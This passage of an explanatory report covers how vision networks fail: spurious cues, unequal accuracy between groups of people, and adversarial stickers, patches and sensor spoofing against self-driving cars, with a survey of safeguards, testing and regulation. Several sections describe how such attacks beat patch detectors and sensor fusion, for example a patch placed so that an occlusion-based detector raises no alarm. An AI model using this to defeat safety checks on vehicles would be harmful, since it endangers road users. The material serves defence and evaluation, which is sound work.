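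These tests probably understate what the two methods can do, because Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on pictures the network had already seen and applied group DRO to a network that was already biased. The method that did best overall, which Bender had helped develop, uses an image generator to make new training pictures and an expert to label them. It needs no group labels, but the "expert" in the tests was another network trained on balanced data, which a developer may not have.

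Sometimes the training data contain no exceptions to the spurious pattern. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares the usual Waterbirds data with a version in which the background always matches the bird. Worst-group accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.4% with ordinary training, and from 79.1% to 61.5% with an older method similar to Just Train Twice. Last-layer retraining may be more useful here than methods that look for exceptions, because developers can collect a small balanced set later.

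The exceptions in the training data may also differ from those a network meets in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one method that had done very well on the original CelebA pictures lost about 35% of its worst-group accuracy when the make-up of the rarest group was changed. This is consistent with the chest X-ray networks that were fair at one hospital but not at another.

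### Unknown cues and several cues at once

Developers can't label a cue that they haven't noticed. Delzer and Bender tried a tool that groups pictures by the parts that most influenced the network, but they could not get usable group labels for four of their nine datasets. They doubted whether someone who didn't already know the cue could repeat some of the successes, because those took so much adjustment. A first network's mistakes are also an unreliable guide to spurious cues because, as *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) points out, some pictures are just difficult or wrongly labelled.

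Even when developers identify one cue, a network may switch to another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, made a dataset of city and country cars. The background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car 95% of the time, and only 0.25% of the training pictures had both a misleading background and a misleading object. If a developer balances only the backgrounds, the object still predicts the answer 95% of the time, so training is likely to make the network rely on it more.

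Li and colleagues also discovered a spurious cue in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cardboard boxes had a Chinese watermark, often a factory's name. When the researchers put a similar watermark on test pictures, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on boxes rose by 40 points. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures to reduce its reliance on texture lost less overall accuracy, 17.3 points, but its accuracy on boxes rose by 52 points. It seems to have relied more on the watermark to recognise boxes.

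The trade-off can be avoided. With CutMix, a training method that pastes part of one picture into another, the watermark raised accuracy on boxes by only 22 points. It raised the accuracy of CLIP models, which had learned from far more pictures, by 12 to 16 points, so larger datasets reduced reliance on the cue but did not eliminate it. Li and colleagues developed a method that reduces reliance on several cues at once, but developers have to know what kinds of cue to look for. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) also reports reducing reliance on several cues at once, on both artificial and real images.

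### Bias between groups of people

Methods that work on images of birds help less with images of people. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) found that most bias-reduction methods did not reliably beat ordinary training with well-chosen settings. The table shows performance on the worse-off of two groups in each dataset. The groups are land and water backgrounds in Waterbirds, white people and others in UTKFace (a face dataset), and light and dark skin in Fitz17k (pictures of skin conditions).

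| Method | Waterbirds (accuracy) | UTKFace (accuracy) | Fitz17k (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2% | 91.8% | 0.884 |
| Random augmentation | 84.5% | 92.2% | 0.902 |
| Group DRO | 84.5% | 91.4% | 0.901 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.1% | 91.6% | 0.886 |

Last-layer retraining clearly helped only on the Waterbirds images. Tan and colleagues suggest that differences between groups of people are subtler and more persistent than a link between an object and its background, and they warn against using Waterbirds to judge fairness.

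Random augmentation, which randomly distorts the training pictures and changes their colours, was the most dependable method. By the researchers' count, it left neither group worse off on any of the seven datasets they tested. But the gap between groups widened slightly on five of them, because the better-off group often gained more.

Whether a change makes a network fairer depends on the measure of fairness. Suppose a network is right for 95% of one group and 85% of another. One change raises these figures to 98% and 90%, while another lowers both to 84%. Only the second closes the gap, but it makes the network less accurate for both groups. Tan and colleagues found that this happens in practice, as a method that directly penalises differences between groups performed worse for both groups on five of the seven datasets. They therefore prefer changes that harm neither group.

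These tests involved classifiers, and face matchers may respond differently. More varied training pictures can probably help a matcher, as the results of some Chinese algorithms suggest. But the training set needs many different people from each group, with several pictures of each person. Equal numbers from each group may still not produce equal errors, as with the women in the chest X-ray data.

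Developers could use synthetic faces to add training examples without photographing more people, but the image generator also learns from photographs. If few of those show older Black women, for example, the faces it generates of them may look too alike to train a matcher to distinguish real ones. Developers would still need to test the matcher on photographs of real people.

### Why some fairness measures conflict

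Even with ideal training data, a network may be unable to satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness. Suppose it checks scans from 1,000 people in each of two groups for a disease that affects 300 people in group A and 100 in group B. In both groups, the network flags 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Healthy people flagged | 70 | 90 |
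| Share of flagged people who are ill | 77% | 47% |

The last row is the predictive value. If a share p of a group is ill, the network flags a share t of the ill and a share f of the healthy, then

predictive value = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The error rates t and f are the same in both groups, but p differs, so the predictive values differ. A flag is usually right in group A but usually wrong in group B.

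To raise group B's predictive value to 77% and still detect 80% of its ill members, the network would have to flag only about 23 of the group's healthy people. Its false positive rate would then be 2.6% in group B and 10% in group A. The groups can have equal false positive rates and equal predictive values only if their detection rates differ. In this example, the detection rate would have to be 3.9 times as high in group B as in group A, such as 80% in group B and 21% in group A. The conflict disappears only if the disease is equally common in both groups or the network never flags a healthy person.

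Which measure matters more depends on the decision. A healthy person's chance of an unnecessary biopsy depends on the false positive rate, while a doctor deciding whether to order one needs to know the predictive value. Improving one measure can also worsen another. Yang and colleagues found across many models that those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case predictive value, which they consider alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis.

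## What protects a deployed perception system when its network errs?

Instead of letting a car act on one network's reading of one picture, engineers can make it compare several frames, check a map, use other sensors, look for signs of tampering and slow down when the evidence conflicts. These safeguards correct many errors, but a second one adds little if the same problem defeats both. Face recognition and medical imaging systems usually have fewer safeguards, so they depend more on testing before release and monitoring afterwards.

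### Several frames and several views

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h towards a crossroads where someone has put stickers on the stop sign. Its camera takes 30 pictures a second, and its object detector misses the sign in most of them.

A car can ignore brief errors by combining frames. If it reports a sign only after detecting it in ten frames in a row, it will ignore a false sign that appears on a billboard for an eighth of a second, or about four frames, but not one that stays for half a second, or 15 frames. The rule delays detection by a third of a second, in which this car travels almost 5 metres. It also makes real signs easier to hide, because stickers only have to interrupt each run of detections before it reaches ten frames. Spatial memorization makes real signs harder to hide, because one detection may be enough for the car to remember a sign.

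*AdROD* (2026) cites earlier tests suggesting that a car breaks a traffic rule only if its detector fails over many frames. Stickers can cause a failure that long because they stay on the sign the whole time the car is approaching.

A second camera lets the car view an object from another angle. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes adding a side camera and tests the idea in a driving simulator. This could help because some printed patterns stop working at steep angles. But the second camera doesn't help if both cameras use the same network and the pattern works from both angles.

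### Maps and plausibility checks

If a car's map includes a stop sign, the car can stop there even if its camera misses the sign. The map can also help expose a fake sign, but it can't help with new signs, recently moved signs or temporary roadworks.

The car also needs a rule for when the map and camera disagree. Always trusting the camera would remove the map's protection against stickers, while always trusting the map would make the car ignore stop signs installed after the map was made. Choosing the more cautious response avoids both problems, but a fake sign can then make the car stop unnecessarily.

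A plausibility check compares an output with other information the system has. In McAfee's test, a strip of tape made a Tesla read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. That is the highest speed limit in the United States, used on only one toll road in Texas, so a simple check could have rejected the reading. The same check would probably accept 45 mph, the reading McAfee first aimed for.

If the stickers make the network label the stop sign "Speed Limit 45", the car could reject that label because the sign is octagonal. If the network misses the sign, the car has no label to check and needs another clue, such as a stop line painted on the road.

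### Cameras, radar and lidar

Sensor fusion combines measurements from different kinds of sensor. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them. It works in fog and rain but records little detail. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a detailed three-dimensional map of points.

*SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), describes two main ways to combine data from different sensors. Early fusion merges the raw or lightly processed data before a network detects objects. In late fusion, each sensor's software detects objects separately, and the system then matches the results. For example, the car can project the lidar's box around an object onto the camera image, then divide the area it shares with the camera's box by the total area the two boxes cover. If each box covers 100 pixels and they share 60,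 the result is 60/140, or 43%. If the car requires an overlap of 50%, it would treat the boxes as two different objects.

The car also needs a rule for what to do when only one sensor reports an obstacle. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real obstacles and reports a false one in 1% of empty scenes, and the sensors' errors are independent.

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False obstacles |
|---|---|---|
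| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 2% |
| Brake only if both report one | 2% | 0.01% |

An attacker who fools one sensor can fake an obstacle under the first rule and hide one under the second.

Sensor fusion is most useful against errors about distance and solid objects. An image of a pedestrian projected onto the road has no depth, so lidar measures only flat tarmac. For a stop sign, lidar may detect a plate on a pole and perhaps its octagonal outline, but it normally can't detect the word "STOP", so the extra sensors do little to correct a misread sign.

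### Attacks on combined sensors

Sensor fusion can fail even when an attacker disturbs only one sensor. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five research systems on recorded driving data. They blurred the camera pictures or distorted them as an extra lens would, and left the radar data unchanged. Moderate changes to the pictures severely degraded both object detection and distance estimates. Changes to the radar data alone did less harm.

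Zhou and colleagues explain that these systems depend heavily on the detailed camera data and filter the sparse radar data before using it. Accurate radar data therefore couldn't compensate for a bad camera image. The experiment simulated the attacks and did not include stickers, so it is better evidence of how these systems weight their sensors than of what a sticker would do.

Other researchers have fooled several sensors at once. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes three such attacks:

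- In 2021, Cao and colleagues used 3D-printed objects that both cameras and lidar failed to detect. The objects evaded every fusion system they tested.
- In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues sent false signals to the lidar and compromised all eight perception algorithms they tested, some of which used lidar alone. Khan and colleagues explain that this attack keeps the lidar data consistent with the camera picture, which makes it hard to detect.
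- In 2024, Li and colleagues attacked cameras, lidar and radar together with a single object.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that their repeating patterns also misled a system that combined a stereo camera with lidar. Existing defences did not stop the attack, so the researchers proposed one that detects and suppresses false distances using the similarity scores from matching the stereo camera's two images.

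These attacks defeat the assumption that when two sensors agree, both are right. They are usually harder to carry out than putting a sticker on a sign, and most of the evidence comes from research systems. Khan and colleagues found few studies of attacks on sensor fusion and no defences that adequately account for consistency between sensors. They also demonstrated an attack that combined an infrared laser with false lidar signals, but only in simulation.

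### Do cars need lidar?

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive using their eyes, and that extra sensors can reduce safety because the car must choose between them when their readings conflict. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines cameras with radar and lidar so that each can compensate for the others' weaknesses.

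Musk is right that disagreement between sensors can cause problems, as the false obstacles in the table show. But removing a sensor leaves the camera's errors in place and takes away a measurement that might have exposed them. An extra sensor helps only if the car uses it, however. Teslas had forward radar in 2020, when one braked for a projected pedestrian, so that car evidently did not require the radar to agree before braking.

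For detecting obstacles, the case for adding lidar is stronger, because lidar measures distance without relying on a picture. The choice matters much less for reading signs. Comparing the companies' crash records isn't enough to settle the dispute, because their cars also differ in maps, routes and human supervision.

### Detecting patches while the car is driving

A patch detector searches each picture for adversarial patches, then removes any suspicious area or flags it for the rest of the system. It might find a brightly patterned sticker but can miss one that looks natural.

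*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested several defences against altered signs that looked natural. Most stopped only some of the attacks, even at high strength. One, NAPGuard, left normal sign detection almost unaffected, at 97%, but seemed to give the weakest protection. Another, ContraNet, detected altered signs only when they had no text.

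Some patch detectors cover parts of the image in turn and raise an alarm if the network's label changes. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) shows how this can fail with a 50 km/h sign. The network labeled the uncovered sign correctly, but labeled it 100 km/h when a mask covered certain areas. An attacker can cover one of those areas with a patch that also makes the network label the sign 100 km/h. The label is then the same whether the patch is visible or covered, so the detector raises no alarm.

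*AdROD* describes a defence that can run several versions of the detector when one may not be enough. In an outdoor test, a car started 20 metres from a stop sign with an adversarial patch on it and drove towards the sign. The defence detected the sign despite the patch, with little use of the extra versions. This is useful evidence that the defence works against this patch, but attackers may adapt to it, as they have to other defences without a guarantee.

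### Slowing down or stopping safely

When the layers give conflicting results, the car can slow down, warn the driver or stop somewhere safe. This fallback works only if the car detects a problem, so it isn't triggered when every layer misses a stop sign.

A late detection can still be useful if the car brakes harder. The 2025 simulator study also adjusted the braking to the car's speed and its distance from the sign. The stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 50 km/h, gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 32 metres, while emergency braking at 8 m/s² takes 12 metres. If the stickers stop fooling the network 10 metres from the sign, a car braking that hard would still overshoot by about 2 metres. At 40 km/h, emergency braking takes just under 8 metres, so the car could stop in time, but the car behind could hit it.

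### Layers that fail together

Suppose two layers each fail in 1% of cases. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or once in 10,000. If the second fails whenever the first does, both fail once in 100. In general:

chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

Layers can fail together without influencing each other. Suppose a car has two layers and faces a low sun on 1% of drives. Each layer fails on half of those drives and on 0.5% of the others, so its overall failure rate is about 1%. But both layers fail on about 0.25% of drives, which is 25 times the rate you get by multiplying their overall failure rates.

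An attacker can make the layers fail more often by choosing the conditions they face. The table illustrates this with invented failure rates for the stickered stop sign. The first column of figures shows averages over many signs and stickers. The second shows the rates when the attacker has chosen a sign too new to be on the map and stickers that the patch detector always misses.

| What fails | On average | With the attacker's choices |
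|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the sign throughout the approach | 30% | 30% |
| The map lacks the sign | 5% | 100% |
| The patch detector misses the stickers | 50% | 100% |
| The driver doesn't notice the sign | 10% | 10% |
| All four fail, if we multiply the rates | 0.075% | 3% |

Based on the averages, about one car in 1,300 would run the stop sign. At this crossroads, the figure would be about one in 33 because two of the four layers no longer help.

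Layers of protection work best when they have different weaknesses. A second detector trained on similar pictures may fail on the same sticker. In research on driving models, patches made to fool one model also fooled others. A map made before the stickers went up doesn't share this weakness. But if the map is updated from the cameras of passing cars, the stickers could eventually cause the sign to disappear from the map too. Human review of face matches has a similar problem, because the software and the reviewer both judge by resemblance.

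### Testing by group and condition

An overall failure rate of 1% would hide the 50% failure rate in low sun. Developers therefore need to test a system separately in each condition and for each group of people. They should test with the same settings they will use in practice, including the face-match threshold.

Showing that a system rarely fails takes many tests. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. A developer therefore needs about 300 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that it is below one in 10,000. Four groups of people and five kinds of lighting make 20 combinations, so meeting even the 1% standard in each takes about 6,000 tests.

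Testing covers only the conditions that developers think of, so they also need to monitor the system in use. They usually don't know the right answer for each new picture, but they can look for unusual patterns, such as camera readings that often conflict with the map. Users and companies can share what they learn through incident reports. The table shows what each step could have done about some recorded failures.

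| Failure | Testing before use | Monitoring in use | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police face searches in Britain | Would have shown the gap between groups at the police threshold | Could have revealed it if police had recorded wrong matches | Could have told the data regulator over a year sooner |
| Rite Aid's false matches | Could have shown the effect of poor pictures | Would have flagged 900 alerts for one picture in five days | Could have connected complaints from different shops |
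| Pneumonia network | Would have shown weaker results within each hospital | Could have shown more errors at a new hospital | Little help, because missed cases often go unnoticed |
| Tape on a speed limit sign | Would have found the problem only if testers tried altered signs | Could have flagged 85 mph readings on 35 mph roads | McAfee told both companies, but neither announced a fix for existing cameras |

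According to Khan and colleagues, the US road safety regulator received reports of 617 crashes involving autonomous vehicles between July 2021 and May 2024. Crash reports would not include errors that drivers corrected in time.

### Standards and rules for vehicles

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when a vehicle system works as designed but its design isn't good enough for the situation. Manufacturers following it identify such situations, test the system in them and search for unknown ones. The standard covers a camera that can't read a snow-covered sign but excludes cybersecurity threats, so a deliberate sticker attack falls largely under other standards. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including training data, testing and monitoring after release. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires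 them.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks is also voluntary. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, which helps testers decide which attacks to try, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. Cars with these systems must check that the driver is paying attention, and manufacturers must report safety-critical events. The rule therefore relies heavily on the driver to correct the system's errors, as Tesla did in its 2019 reply about the lane stickers.

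A driverless car can't rely on a driver to catch its network's errors. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for such vehicles. Manufacturers will need a safety management system and a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The draft rules also required them to record safety data in the vehicle and report significant events (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Such records could help investigators find out whether a car detected a sign before a crash.

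### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main technical requirements on "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions, and they may use backup systems or fail-safe plans to make a system robust. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against adversarial examples, which the article mentions by name.

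Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, including of the people the system will be used on. Providers must look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to reduce them.

Neither article gives a maximum error rate or a maximum gap between groups. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, try to connect the Act's legal terms with machine learning research, to help the people writing the technical standards. Delays to those standards are one reason the EU postponed the requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set these dates:

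| High-risk system | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Face recognition and other listed biometric uses | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in cars | Not directly |

The EU AI Act treats cars differently. Its *Annex I* lists motor vehicle laws in Section B, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to products covered by that section. Instead, the EU must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new technical rules for vehicles, as the European Commission's *Article 109* page explains. Articles 10 and 15 therefore don't directly require a carmaker to test its sign reader against stickers.

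The 2026 changes also leave a gap, because a high-risk system already on the market before the rules apply to it has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, such as police forces, must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act doesn't bind British or US police, who made the wrongful arrests described earlier.

Providers and users of AI systems can now process sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain biases, which should make it easier to test for racial bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. For high-risk systems, the Act also requires monitoring after release, and the European Union has told the Commission to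 publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.
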